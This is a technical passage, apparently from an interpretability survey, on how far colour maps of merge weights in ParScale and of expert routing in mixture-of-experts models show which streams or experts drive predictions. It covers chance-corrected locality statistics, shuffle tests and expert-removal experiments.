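Attention weights also determine only part of a contribution, because each one multiplies a value vector from an earlier position. For years, researchers took large attention weights as a sign that a model was relying on the corresponding words. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights in text classifiers often disagreed with other measures of importance, and that very different weights could leave a prediction almost unchanged. In the extreme case, where two streams have identical outputs, moving weight from one to the other doesn't change the prediction at all.

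Kobayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, argued for measuring the length of the weighted vector, so that a large weight on a tiny vector yields a small value. For parallel streams this would mean comparing the lengths of $w_i y_i$. This measure improves on the weight alone but ignores direction. A vector can be long yet raise the logits of A and B by the same amount, in which case it contributes nothing to the margin between them.

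More recent work has moved towards calibrating attention weights against interventions. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines the influence of a piece of the input by how much removing it changes the probability of the model's response. Averaging attention over all heads was quite inaccurate by this standard in some settings, and individual heads varied widely. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about the shortest field goal in an American football game, one head in layer 19 attended to the three distances in the match report, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to apparently unrelated words.

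AT2, the method Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed, therefore gives every head its own coefficient. They remove random parts of the input for a set of training examples, record how the probability of the response changes, and fit the coefficients so that the weighted sum of attention predicts those changes. On new examples, AT2 performed about as well as approaches that need many removals each time, with a fraction of the computation. So attention weights carry information about influence, but the researchers needed removal experiments to learn which weights were reliable.

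Merge weights in ParScale are an easier case than attention weights in one respect, because only the unembedding and the softmax come after the merge. The logit split is therefore exact without any fitting. An attention weight in layer 6, by contrast, affects the output through every layer above it. A read weight in the middle of a hyper-connected model is much more like the attention weight, since a dozen or more sublayers may still transform what it passes on.

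## Colouring text by the stream with the largest weight

A ParScale model computes one set of merge weights per position, so it is easy to colour a text by the stream with the largest weight. A researcher runs the model over the text, finds the stream with the largest weight at each position and uses that stream's colour. Chen and colleagues published text coloured this way in an appendix to the ParScale paper.

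They used their largest model size, 4.4 billion parameters, trained on a general text collection called the Pile, with two, four and eight streams. The three passages come from the standard datasets WikiText, GSM8K and RACE. The WikiText passage, from a collection of Wikipedia articles, follows the cricket side Somerset through a tournament. The GSM8K passage is a school maths problem, with its worked answer, about a baker who needs 3 eggs for every 2 cups of flour. The RACE passage, from a set of reading-comprehension exams, describes three children's books about the universe. Each passage appears once for each number of streams. In the scaling experiments, they trained a new model for each number of streams, so a colour in the two-stream version is unrelated to the same colour in the eight-stream version.

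Chen and colleagues observe what they call locality in the maps, where nearby tokens often share the stream with the largest weight, especially when there are few streams. They don't report how often neighbouring tokens match, how often they would match by chance, or how many tokens each stream has the largest weight for. They also describe the weights as each stream's "contribution ratio" to the next token, although a stream with a smaller weight can supply most of a token's lead over an alternative token.

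### How often neighbours match by chance

Some agreement between neighbours comes for free. Let $s_i$ be the share of tokens in a passage that stream $i$ wins. If the winners fell in random order, two neighbouring tokens would both go to stream $i$ with probability $s_i^2$, so the chance rate of agreement is

$$M_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{P} s_i^2.$$

With equal shares, this sum is 0.5 for two streams and 0.125 for eight. Its reciprocal is the effective stream count, which is 1 if one stream wins every token and $P$ if all $P$ streams win equally often.

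The table gives the chance rate for several cases, along with two figures about runs, which are unbroken stretches of one colour. The average run length is $1/(1-M_0)$. The last column is an estimate for a text of 129 tokens, which is how many words and punctuation marks the cricket passage contains. (Its true token count is somewhat higher, because tokenisers split rare names such as "Trescothick".)

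| Streams and their shares of wins | Neighbours that match by chance | Average run | Typical longest run in 129 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, equal | 50% | 2.0 | 7 |
| Two, 80% and 20% | 68% | 3.1 | 16 |
| Four, equal | 25% | 1.3 | 4 |
| Eight, equal | 12.5% | 1.1 | 3 |

With two evenly matched streams, a passage of this length will more often than not contain a run of seven tokens in one colour by chance, which a reader will probably take for a pattern. If one stream has the largest weight for 80% of the tokens, even a run of 16 is unremarkable.

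Locality is hard to compare between models with different numbers of streams, because neighbouring tokens match by chance more often when there are fewer streams. If each token kept its predecessor's winning stream half the time and otherwise drew one at random from all the streams, neighbours would match 75% of the time with two streams, 63% with four and 56% with eight. Runs would average 4.0 tokens with two streams and 2.3 with eight, even though the tendency to carry over is the same.

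Subtracting the chance rate doesn't fix this. The excess over chance is 25 percentage points with two streams and 44 with eight, which reverses the ranking. A better measure divides the excess by the largest excess possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{M - M_0}{1 - M_0},$$

where $M$ is the observed rate. This gives 0.5 for all three stream counts. So the greater locality that Chen and colleagues saw at small $P$ may be an accurate description of the colours and still not reflect any difference in how the models assign weight.

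### A shuffle test

To check directly for clustering, the analyst lists the stream with the largest weight for each token and counts the neighbouring pairs that match, then shuffles the list several thousand times, recounting after each shuffle. Shuffling keeps each stream's share of tokens and changes only the order.

In a 20-token passage, stream A might have the largest weight on 12 tokens and stream B on the other 8, in alternating runs of 5, 4, 5, 4 and 2. Of the 19 neighbouring pairs, 15 match, or 79%. The shuffled lists average 49%, and only about 0.6% of them have at least as many matches as the real order, so the clustering is very unlikely to be luck. If A instead had the largest weight on 18 tokens and B on two isolated ones in the middle, 15 of the 19 pairs would still match, but the shuffled lists would average 81%, so the same agreement rate would be no evidence of clustering.

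Passages as short as those in the appendix could reveal only fairly strong clustering. For 129 tokens and two evenly matched streams, the rate produced by chance alone falls between 41% and 59% about 19 times in 20.

A plain shuffle can also give a positive result for uninteresting reasons. If stream 1 has the largest weight for most of the maths text and stream 2 for most of the prose, neighbours in the pooled passages will match more often than in the shuffled text because they come from the same passage. Shuffling within each passage removes this effect. Fragments of a single word may also share the same top stream, since later fragments are often easy to predict from earlier ones. Treating whole words as the units would address this.

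The winner, meaning the stream with the largest weight, might depend only on which token the model has just read. For instance, one stream might always win after a comma. To test this, an analyst can shuffle winners only among occurrences of the same token across a large body of text. Any agreement above the level found after shuffling has to come from context.

Blocks of colour can appear even if the weighting network has not learned to divide the text into stretches. Neighbouring positions share nearly all of their context, so the network's input vectors may well be similar from one token to the next, and almost any smooth function of similar vectors would produce such blocks. A useful control is to replace the trained weighting network with a randomly initialised one and measure the run lengths again. If they barely change, the blocks come mostly from the similarity of the vectors rather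 than from the network's training.

### What a colour leaves out

If stream 1 of a two-stream model has merge weights of 0.51, 0.52, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.51 on five successive tokens, the map shows the fourth token in stream 2's colour and the rest in stream 1's. Weights of 0.95, 0.94, 0.95, 0.06 and 0.93 produce the same map. In the first case, the model roughly averages its streams on all five tokens, and a drop of 0.02 changes the colour at the fourth. With eight streams, the largest weight may be barely more than an eighth.

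ParScale's smoothing gives every weight a minimum of $\epsilon/P$, with $\epsilon = 0.1$. It shrinks every lead by a tenth but never changes which stream has the largest weight, because it rescales all the weights in the same way. An analyst can recover the weighting network's unsmoothed weights by computing $(w_i - \epsilon/P)/(1-\epsilon)$.

It is also unclear which token each colour describes. After reading "Trinidad and Tobago" in the cricket passage, the model computes a set of merge weights and uses them to predict the next word, "beat". The colour for those weights could go on either "Tobago" or "beat". Chen and colleagues describe the coloured tokens as "primarily contributed" by a stream, which suggests the predicted token, but they don't state the convention. A program that prints the weights next to the input text would colour the token just read.

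Shifting every colour by one token leaves the run lengths unchanged, but it could invalidate a claim about what a stream specialises in. A stream that appears to specialise in full stops under one convention appears to specialise in the openings of sentences under the other.

If the colour does belong to the predicted token, it still doesn't depend on which token that is, because the model fixes the merge weights before it scores any candidate and applies the same weights to all of them. In the cricket passage, the batsman Wes Durston makes 57, and the number would have the same colours if he had made 58. The stream with the largest weight therefore can't explain why a model preferred one token to another at the same position.

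The passages come from a dataset, not from the model's own output. The model predicted the next token at every position, and its prediction may not have matched the token that followed. Few language models would expect "Durston" after "Wes", for example. If a model gave that name a probability of 1%, the colour on it marks the stream with the most weight in a prediction that mostly favoured other tokens. At other points the next token is almost certain. The maths passage includes calculator annotations that give a sum and its result, and a stream hardly needs to be specialised to copy that result shortly afterwards. A researcher would need text that the model generated itself to map how streams share the work of writing.

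### Displays that keep more of the information

A stacked bar above each token can show all the merge weights, but bars with eight segments are hard to read at the size of ordinary text. A simpler alternative is to use the colour of the stream with the largest weight and fade it towards grey as the gap between the two largest weights narrows. Drawing the marks in the gaps between words would also avoid having to choose which of the two adjacent tokens to mark, since each prediction falls after one token and before the next.

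Weights alone don't show what each stream contributed. A second row could show each stream's contribution to the logit margin between the actual token and the highest-scoring alternative. In ParScale, this margin can be split exactly among the streams, as the previous section explained. A stream's contribution can be negative, so this row needs a scale with both positive and negative values.

It would also help to record which token each stream ranks first on its own. If all the streams rank the same token first, the merged model does too, whatever the weights, because the token's lead over any other is an average of positive leads. The weights can still change the model's confidence. A display could leave such words uncoloured, so that colour marked only the places where the weights might have decided the top prediction. It is not known how much colour would remain in the ParScale passages,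 but that amount would be a better measure of the weights' importance than the present maps.

A picture with all of these rows takes longer to read than a coloured paragraph, and it can still mislead if someone chooses passages because they look good. Reporting win shares, leads and chance-corrected agreement for the whole corpus would guard against that.

### How much the weights matter

Before choosing learned weights for ParScale, Chen and colleagues tried several methods of merging two streams. They trained a separate 0.5-billion-parameter model on Python code for each method.

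| Merging rule | Loss | Improvement over one stream | Share of the best improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stream, no merging | 1.1518 | | |
| Linear layer | 1.1323 | 0.0195 | 81% |
| Plain average | 1.1288 | 0.0230 | 95% |
| Learned weights, no smoothing | 1.1284 | 0.0234 | 97% |
| Learned weights, smoothing of 0.1 | 1.1276 | 0.0242 | 100% |

Learned weights with smoothing beat the plain average by 0.0012, or 5% of the total gain. Without smoothing, the advantage falls to 0.0004. Adding a second stream raises the probability the model gives the correct token by about 2.4% on average, and learned weights with smoothing account for roughly 0.1 points of that.

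The linear layer did worse than averaging, even though it can in principle learn to average. A more flexible way of merging the streams therefore does not guarantee a better model.

The difference of 0.0012 may not be reliable, because the table has one run per rule and no error bars. Small changes elsewhere in the design shifted the loss by similar amounts. With two streams and smoothed weights, different ways of distinguishing the streams gave losses between 1.1260 and 1.1281. The main scaling experiments include runs with the same model sizes on the same kind of data, but their losses are about 0.02 higher (1.1722 with one stream and 1.1507 with two), and the paper doesn't explain why. In those runs the second stream improved the loss by 0.0215 instead of 0.0242. These two estimates differ by 0.0027, more than twice the apparent benefit of learned weights. The evidence suggests that this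 benefit is small, but it doesn't support a figure as precise as 5%.

But if the weights mattered on only 1% of tokens, the same 0.0012 would raise the probability of the correct token by about 13% in those places. A colour map restricted to those tokens might be informative.

The compared models were also trained under different weighting rules. When the weights are learned, a stream may do badly in places where it gets little weight, so equalising the weights after training could worsen results by far more than 0.0012. The maps also come from models about eight times as large, trained on general text and in some cases with eight streams, where weighting could have a larger effect.

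### How similar the streams' errors are

The weights matter less the more alike the streams are, and the fitted error correlations from the previous section (0.89 for code, 0.90 for general text) suggest considerable similarity. The derivation behind those figures starts from the relative error in stream $i$'s probability for a token,

$$\Delta p_i = \frac{\hat p_i - p}{p},$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the stream's estimate and $p$ the true probability. For small errors that average out to zero, the avoidable part of the loss is about half the mean squared error. Chen and colleagues then assume that the model averages its streams' probabilities with equal weights, that the streams are equally good and that the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. The mean squared error of an average of $P$ such streams is $(1+(P-1)\rho)/P$ times that of one stream. With $E$ for the unavoidable loss and $R$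 for the avoidable loss of a single stream, this gives

$$L = E + R\,\frac{1+(P-1)\rho}{P}.$$

If the errors were independent ($\rho = 0$), two streams would halve the avoidable loss. At $\rho = 0.89$, two streams remove only 5% of it, and adding more streams can't remove more than 11% in total.

That ceiling fits the measurements poorly. If $\rho$ is constant, adding a second stream to the 0.5-billion-parameter code models in the main experiments should lower the loss by 0.028, and going from four to eight streams should lower it by 0.008. The measured reductions were 0.022 and 0.012, so the benefit fades more slowly than a constant correlation allows. The logarithmic law that Chen and colleagues prefer has no ceiling and fits better overall. It explains 99.78% of the variation in loss for code and 99.87% for general text, against 99.59% and 99.68% for the constant-correlation law.

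Solving the formula for $\rho$ separately at each stream count, with the fitted value of $E$, gives 0.92 for two streams, 0.90 for four and 0.89 for eight. At 4.4 billion parameters the values are 0.90, 0.89 and 0.87. The decline may mean that streams in larger sets are more diverse, or it may come from some other mismatch between the formula and the data.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that each stream alone performs as well as an ordinary single-stream model. Training gives no particular reason to expect this. Raaschou-jensen, Kaya and Elliott (2026) point out in *BatchParScale* that the training loss applies to the merged output, not to the individual streams. If each stream of the small two-stream code model, running alone, had a loss 0.05 above that of the single-stream model, the implied correlation would drop from 0.92 to 0.75. Running the streams one at a time would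 show whether the assumption holds, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

A correlation of 0.89 also doesn't make the streams interchangeable. If two streams' errors are typically the same size, the typical difference between them is still 46% as large as a typical error. The streams can therefore rank the top candidates differently when those candidates have close scores.

In other designs, too, two streams can be similar without being equally important. *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) compares the two streams of a different architecture in two ways. The first uses CKA (centred kernel alignment), which scores how similar two sets of internal vectors are. The second is an intervention that zeroes both streams, then keeps each one in turn and measures how far it restores the predictions. In one variant of the architecture, the streams had similar vectors across many layers, yet keeping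 stream 1 consistently restored the predictions more than keeping stream 0.

### Early collapse and what smoothing does about it

A feedback loop probably contributed to the early collapse, in which ParScale's weighting network put nearly all the weight on a few streams. The training signal that reaches a stream's prefix through the merge is proportional to that stream's weight, so a stream that starts slightly ahead learns faster, and as it improves, the network gives it more weight. Chen and colleagues compare the problem to load imbalance in mixture-of-experts models, where most tokens can go to a few experts.

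A stream that colours many tokens may not have a special function. Its random starting values may be why it often has the largest weight. Retraining the model from different starting values would help to distinguish between these explanations, as long as the analyst matches streams between the two runs by their behaviour.

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues describe the smoothing as a load-balancing regulariser that stops a few streams from dominating early on. The floor keeps all the prefixes learning, but smoothing doesn't push the streams towards having the largest weight equally often. In a two-stream model, one stream could have a weight of 0.95 and the other 0.05 on every token and still satisfy the rule, and the map would then have a single colour and perfect locality.

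The two-stream model trained without smoothing finished with a loss of 1.1284. If one stream had kept all the weight, the model would have been little more than a single-stream model with a learned prefix, and its loss would presumably have stayed close to 1.1518. The collapse was therefore either temporary or incomplete, though the paper doesn't report the final weights. The smoothed run's loss was only 0.0008 lower, so smoothing may have mattered less to the end result than the early behaviour suggests. With eight streams there are more ways for a few to fall behind, but the table has no unsmoothed run at that size.

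### Tests that the released models allow

Chen and colleagues released 67 trained checkpoints, which include the weighting networks, so outside researchers can measure the merge weights directly. Published analyses of those weights are hard to find. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues trained their own ParScale models with four and eight streams on a corpus of short, simple stories. They used these models as baselines for a design in which streams exchange information, and compared the losses.

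Two substitutions in a trained model would help show whether token-by-token changes in the merge weights affect its predictions. The first sets every weight to $1/P$ at every position. The second fixes each stream's weight at its average over a large text. If equal weights raised the loss noticeably and fixed averages did not, the weighting network would be giving certain streams consistently larger weights, and the token-by-token changes shown in a colour map would have little effect on the predictions. If fixed averages also raised the loss, those changes would matter, and a further comparison could identify the tokens where they mattered most. Both experiments only require running the model on existing text, without retraining.

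## Token maps of expert routing

Researchers have already run many such tests on mixture-of-experts models. They were colouring text by expert more than a year before ParScale appeared, and several groups have since removed or swapped experts to test whether routing predicts anything about the output.

### How a router chooses experts

To score the experts in a layer, the router multiplies a token's hidden vector $h$ by a learned matrix $W$. A softmax over the scores of the top $k$ experts, the set $S$, gives the routing weights:

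$$r = W h, \qquad g_e = \frac{e^{r_e}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{r_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_{e \in S} g_e\, E_e(h).$$

Here $E_e(h)$ is the output of expert $e$ and $y$ is the layer's output. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral AI, has 32 layers with eight experts each, and each layer uses two experts per token. If a token's three highest scores at a layer are 2.0, 1.2 and 1.1, the first two experts get weights of 0.69 and 0.31. The third contributes nothing, although its score is only 0.1 below the second's.

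With two active experts, the top one always has at least half the weight, but its share can be smaller when more experts are active. *What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026) reports a typical top-expert weight of about 0.42 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128 experts in each of its 48 layers. The selected weights don't always sum to one. OLMoE, an open model that runs 8 of 64 experts, doesn't rescale them, and they total only about 0.4. A map of the router's choices also leaves out the shared experts that process every token in some models.

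An expert with a large routing weight can still contribute little, because the output that the weight multiplies may be close to zero. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) therefore treats selection by the router as an opportunity for the expert to process a token, not as evidence that the expert had much effect on it.

### Mixtral's coloured text

*Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) includes samples of Python code, mathematics and English in which the background colour of each token marks its first-choice expert. It shows these for the first layer (0), a middle layer (15) and the last layer (31).

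The researchers looked for experts that had specialised in subjects such as mathematics or biology, and were surprised to find no obvious pattern. At all three layers, each expert received a very similar share of the tokens from scientific papers written in LaTeX, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. The shares differed slightly only for a collection of artificially generated maths problems, mainly at the first and last layers.

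The colours seemed to follow syntax more closely. Words such as "self" in Python and "Question" in English often went through a single expert even when they had several tokens. Indentation in code always went to the same experts, particularly at the first and last layers. These observations come from reading the samples, without a count, and they can't separate grammar from token identity. At layer 0, a hidden vector is still close to the token's embedding, so identical tokens will tend to get the same expert whatever their grammatical role.

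Jiang and colleagues counted how often consecutive tokens in eight collections of text shared an expert. The table shows the average over the collections, with the range in brackets.

| Layer | Same first-choice expert | At least one of the two experts in common |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.1% (13.6–14.9%) | 48.0% (44.9–49.9%) |
| 15 | 26.4% (23.6–28.4%) | 63.7% (61.6–67.0%) |
| 31 | 22.7% (19.7–26.3%) | 50.9% (44.5–53.6%) |
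| Random choice | 12.5% | 46.4% |

First choices repeat at close to the random rate at layer 0 and at about twice the random rate at layer 15. The random rates assume that all experts receive equal numbers of tokens, but uneven loads probably don't explain the whole difference. For chance alone to produce a 26.4% repeat rate, the load would have to be as concentrated as if fewer than four of the eight experts shared all the tokens.

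The clustering is real but would be hard to see, because a repetition rate of 26.4% gives an average run of 1.4 tokens in one colour, compared with 1.1 for random choices. When second choices count, agreement is even lower in the last layer, where the rate for the generated maths problems (44.5%) is slightly below chance.

Engineers care about this locality because a device with little memory can keep recently used experts loaded and fetch the others when needed. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that locality is stronger in some models than in others, so Mixtral's rates don't apply to every model. Mixtral may also be unusual in lacking experts that specialize by subject. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, suspect that its experts began as copies of one trained network, which would have made them more alike. *OLMoE* (2024), which compared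 its own model with Mixtral, describes pairs of experts in different layers that together process a substantial fraction of Wikipedia text.

### Token identity, function and subject

*Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (2024) reports that early analyses found routers often send a given token to the same expert regardless of context. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) tested this by keeping the token the same and varying its function. They traced the paths of 500 colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, where a path is the sequence of top-ranked experts across layers. Some colons marked a type in Python code, some introduced what followed, and others separated hours from minutes. Each use produced a visibly distinct bundle of paths.

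To explain this, Ye and colleagues used the router's matrix to split each hidden vector into a part that can affect the choice of expert and a remainder that can't. In six models, information about language, token identity and position in the text lay mostly in the remainder. The part that can affect routing held almost none of this information in the middle layers and more in the early and late layers. This fits Mixtral's samples, where expert choice was most clearly linked to particular tokens at the first and last layers.

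Ye and colleagues also grouped tokens that shared a path through layers 8 to 16 of another model, gpt-oss-20b. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. In a related test, they clustered tokens by the detectable part of their vectors and found 4.3 different tokens in a sample of ten, compared with 1.1 when they clustered by the remainder. An automated judge rated at least 95% of the clusters interpretable in both cases. Clusters of one repeated token are also easy to interpret, so the evidence for grouping by function is the variety of tokens within a cluster.

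Subject matter affects which neurons inside the experts contribute most, though looking only at whole experts can hide this. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored every neuron in the experts of six models by the size of its contribution, taking the expert's routing weight into account. They then selected the top 6.25% in each layer for each kind of text, such as medicine, code or mathematics. Two samples of the same kind shared 58 to 74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared only 15 to 24%. The gap largely persisted when they compared only tokens that occur in every kind of text, so vocabulary alone doesn't explain it. Most experts contained top neurons for several subjects, which helps to explain why Mixtral's expert-by-expert counts looked uniform. Even so, experts with an unusually large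 share of one subject's neurons received 4 to 26 percentage points more of the routing on that subject than on others.

Two studies differ on how broad a single expert's role is. In *RouterInterp* (2026), the features that predict an expert's selection fell into about 11 separate clusters on average, out of a possible 20, in one layer each of OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b. Herbst and colleagues describe experts as narrower, with jobs such as closing brackets in LaTeX. Both accounts could be true, because Herbst and colleagues labelled each expert from passages in which it was highly active, and an expert might have one main job while still receiving many other tokens.

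Routing may also differ between a prompt and the text a model generates. Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon. The two inputs used nearly identical experts in the later layers, but the patterns diverged as the model wrote its answer to the question. When the researchers kept only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers, loss rose by less than 10% on prompts but substantially more on text that included completions. A map based only on prompts can therefore make experts look unnecessary even if they are important during generation.

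### Removing experts

If the first-choice expert matters most, removing it should raise the loss more than removing another active expert. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested this in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. At 200 token positions in each of five layers per model, they set the output of the active expert with the largest routing weight to zero and measured the change in loss, then did the same for the active expert with the smallest weight.

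The difference was statistically reliable in only one of the 15 cases, the last layer of OLMoE, where it was small, at 0.23 standard deviations. If the differences were normally distributed, the heavier expert would matter more at about 59% of positions, compared with 50% by chance. Even this result is uncertain, because a second test based on ranks gave a p-value of 0.019, above the corrected threshold of 0.01. Engmann and colleagues dismissed a similar effect elsewhere because it failed the same kind of check.

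Four measures gathered over a whole text, including how often an expert runs and its average weight, did no better. None predicted reliably in any of the 60 combinations of measure, model and layer. The experiments used 200 positions each, so they could have missed small effects. Routing weight did track how far an expert moved the hidden vector, so the mismatch was mostly between that movement and its effect on the model's prediction.

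Engmann and colleagues also removed several of OLMoE's eight active experts at once, starting with the most heavily weighted. They left the rest of the network intact and measured the average increase in loss across 500 positions.

| Layer | Top expert removed | Top two removed | Top seven removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.028 |
| 7 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.083 |
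| 15 (last) | 0.082 | 0.155 | 0.431 |

An increase of 0.083 lowers the probability of the correct token by about 8%, and an increase of 0.431 lowers it by about 35%. Individual positions varied widely around these averages. With seven experts removed from the last layer, the median increase was below 0.02, but at the worst 5% of positions the probability of the correct token fell by a factor of at least 14.

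Single experts can matter more in other models. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), deleting one expert cut the probability of "brain" after the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%. The KL divergence between the predictions before and after the deletion was 0.468, the largest value in the experiment, compared with an average of 0.232 for the most sensitive layer. A routing map doesn't show which tokens depend this strongly on a single expert.

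### Swapping experts

Replacing one expert with another often changes the layer's output little. *HDA-MoE* (2026) replaced a selected expert with one that had just missed selection. Unless the replaced expert was the top-ranked one, the old and new outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.949, where 1 means the same direction. This high similarity is partly expected, because lower-ranked experts contribute less to the layer's summed output.

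*Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (2026) has a better control, comparing two different selections of experts for the same hidden vector. The experts swapped between the selections had almost unrelated outputs, with similarities below 0.1, yet the two combined outputs had similarities of 0.90 to 0.98. Random selections with the same overlap and weights gave similarities 0.11 to 0.15 lower, so the router's choices were not arbitrary. Those choices can still have little practical value in a single layer. In *UniPool* (2026), replacing the router of one deep layer with random choice had little effect on benchmark accuracy.

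Athmaram and colleagues changed the path that colons in Python type annotations take through Qwen3-30B-A3B. In 32 of the model's 48 layers at once, they raised the router scores of the experts that usually process colons in clock times. The model began writing digits where it would normally have written types, and digits rose from 9% of the output to 79%. When they raised the scores along a random path by the same amount, digits made up 2% of the output. The paper reports a 44-fold effect relative to the random path, but the increase relative to the normal model is about ninefold.

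Paths for subjects had less influence. A path built from Chinese religious words raised the probability of English religious words from 0.12% with a random path to 0.83%, but hardly changed what the model wrote.

These experiments show that a path can be sufficient to change a prediction, but not that the model normally depends on it. The intervention was also strong, raising the typical weight of the top expert from about 0.42 to 0.96. When Athmaram and colleagues removed a single expert that had been selected without intervention, they found no reliable drop specific to the subject. Other experts in the same layer, or later layers, may compensate.

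The digit experiment also complicates attribution in generated text. Forcing the path for only the first four of 12 generated tokens still produced 60% digits. The later digits may be due more to the digits already generated than to the experts that processed them.

### One choice among many

Mixtral routes each token to two experts in each of its 32 layers, so a map of first-choice experts at layer 15 shows only one of the 64 expert outputs used for each token. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the same map would show one of 384. Ye and colleagues found that the part of a token's vector that determines the expert at one layer predicted the top expert at the next layer with only about 35% accuracy, so a map of one layer is a poor substitute for maps of the others.

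The split into logit contributions extends to experts. With the final normalisation's divisor $r$ held fixed and $a$ for its learned constants, the contribution of expert $e$ in layer $l$ to token $v$ is

$$c_{l,e}(v) = \frac{g_{l,e}\; u_v \cdot \big(a \odot E_{l,e}(h_l)\big)}{r}.$$

The full logit also includes terms for the embedding, the attention sublayers and any shared experts. Herbst and colleagues use this kind of attribution to check their labels for experts. Like IG-Lens, it leaves out the effects an expert's output has through later layers.

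Attention also lets experts at earlier positions influence the output. When a model predicts "Paris" after "The capital of France is", the last position can draw on information from the position of "France", which passed through its own sequence of experts. A colour on "is" shows where the router sent one input at one layer. It doesn't show which experts were used at "France", and no single expert produced the output token.

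Current models also have too many experts for a map to give each one a colour that readers can distinguish. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, has 256 experts per layer, according to *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking* (2026).

### Comparing experts with whole-model streams

Locality probably arises in both designs because neighbouring tokens have similar vectors. Wang and colleagues prove that a linear router must give similar scores to sufficiently similar hidden vectors, and they confirm the pattern in five models. But very different vectors can also get the same expert, so two words in the same colour may have little in common.

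The findings about specialisation apply much less well to ParScale streams. Experts have separate parameters, and Mixtral uses only 13 billion of its 47 billion for any one token, whereas ParScale streams share nearly all of their parameters. The streams' prefixes can still change what the network does, as an ordinary prompt does, but an expert devoted to LaTeX brackets is not evidence that a ParScale stream has a similar role.

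A routing map also shows which experts did not process a token. In Mixtral, these are six of the eight experts in each layer. A ParScale map has no equivalent information, because every stream runs in full and has some weight in the merge.

The results from removing experts apply only partly to ParScale. Later layers can compensate for an expert removed from an early layer, but nothing after ParScale's final merge can compensate for a missing stream. The closest comparison is the last expert layer, whose output goes straight to the final normalisation and the unembedding. In all three models that Engmann and colleagues tested, removing the more heavily weighted expert from this layer had a slightly larger effect on average, by 0.23, 0.11 and 0.10 standard deviations, but only OLMoE's figure was distinguishable from zero. Merge weights might predict removal effects better because each multiplies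 a complete prediction, but that needs a separate test.

Hyper-connections have the same problem of depth as expert routing, but they don't make a clear-cut selection as a router does. A label for the stream with the largest weight therefore means little until an analyst has measured how unevenly the model uses its streams.

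## Measuring how trained models use parallel residual streams

DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 86 sublayers, or sites, and the stream with the largest read or write weight can differ from one to the next. Zhao and colleagues ran ordinary web text through the model, recorded the maps for every token and summarised them with four measures.

### Four measures of stream use

For the read and write maps, a stream's share of the load is its weight divided by the sum of all four streams' weights. Winner consistency at a site is the fraction of tokens in a passage won by the most common winning stream. If stream 2 wins 900 of 1,000 tokens, winner consistency is 0.9.

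The effective stream count, which served earlier for shares of wins, here uses each stream's average share of the load over a passage, $\bar p_j$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j \bar p_j^{\,2}}.$$

Average shares of 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05 give a count of 1.87, so a count near two doesn't necessarily mean that two streams split the load evenly.

The count also can't distinguish a site that changes streams between tokens from one that always blends them. Suppose a site reads only stream 0 for 60% of tokens and only stream 1 for the other 40%. Its count is 1.92 and its winner consistency is 0.6. A site that reads 60% from stream 0 and 40% from stream 1 on every token has the same count, but its winner consistency is 1.

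Neither measure reflects the overall size of the weights or the length of the vectors they multiply. For example, write weights of 1.8 and 0.2 give the same shares as 0.18 and 0.02, although the second pair adds only a tenth as much to the streams.

For the residual mixer, the measure is identity deviation, the average absolute difference between the mixer's entries and those of the identity matrix:

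$$\delta = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\big|H^{\mathrm{res}}_{ij} - I_{ij}\big|.$$

In a four-stream model, the average share that each new stream takes from the other three is $2\delta$, because the rows sum to one. A deviation of 0.05 therefore means an average share of 10%.

The last measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Zhao and colleagues average it over the six pairs of streams.

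### Stream use in DeepSeek-V4-Flash

The text was 512 passages of 1,024 tokens each from C4, a collection of English web pages. At a typical site, one stream won the great majority of tokens, and the effective count was about two.

| | Read maps | Write maps |
|---|---|---|
| Winner consistency, mean | 0.871 | 0.905 |
| Winner consistency, median site | 0.931 | 0.988 |
| Effective stream count, mean | 1.998 | 1.775 |
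| Effective stream count, layers 0–21 | 1.971 | 1.467 |
| Effective stream count, layers 22–42 | 2.025 | 2.098 |

The dominant stream changes with depth. Stream 0 or 1 dominates 32 of the 44 read maps in layers 0 to 21, and stream 2 or 3 dominates 36 of the 42 in the layers above. At 33 of the 86 sites, the model reads mainly from one stream and writes mainly to another. Every stream dominates reads or writes at some sites and is the least used at others.

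Zhao and colleagues describe the winners as forming contiguous intervals of layers. For the same map and sublayer type, neighbouring layers share a winner 62.5% of the time, compared with 25% if four equally common winners were distributed at random. But this rate implies that the intervals are short, averaging only 2.6 layers.

Write maps change more with depth than read maps do. In the lower half of the network, attention sublayers write almost entirely to one stream, with an effective stream count of 1.317 and a winner consistency of 0.970. Feed-forward sublayers in the upper half spread their output over 2.360 effective streams, and their winner consistency is lower, at 0.823.

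### What a token map would show at one site

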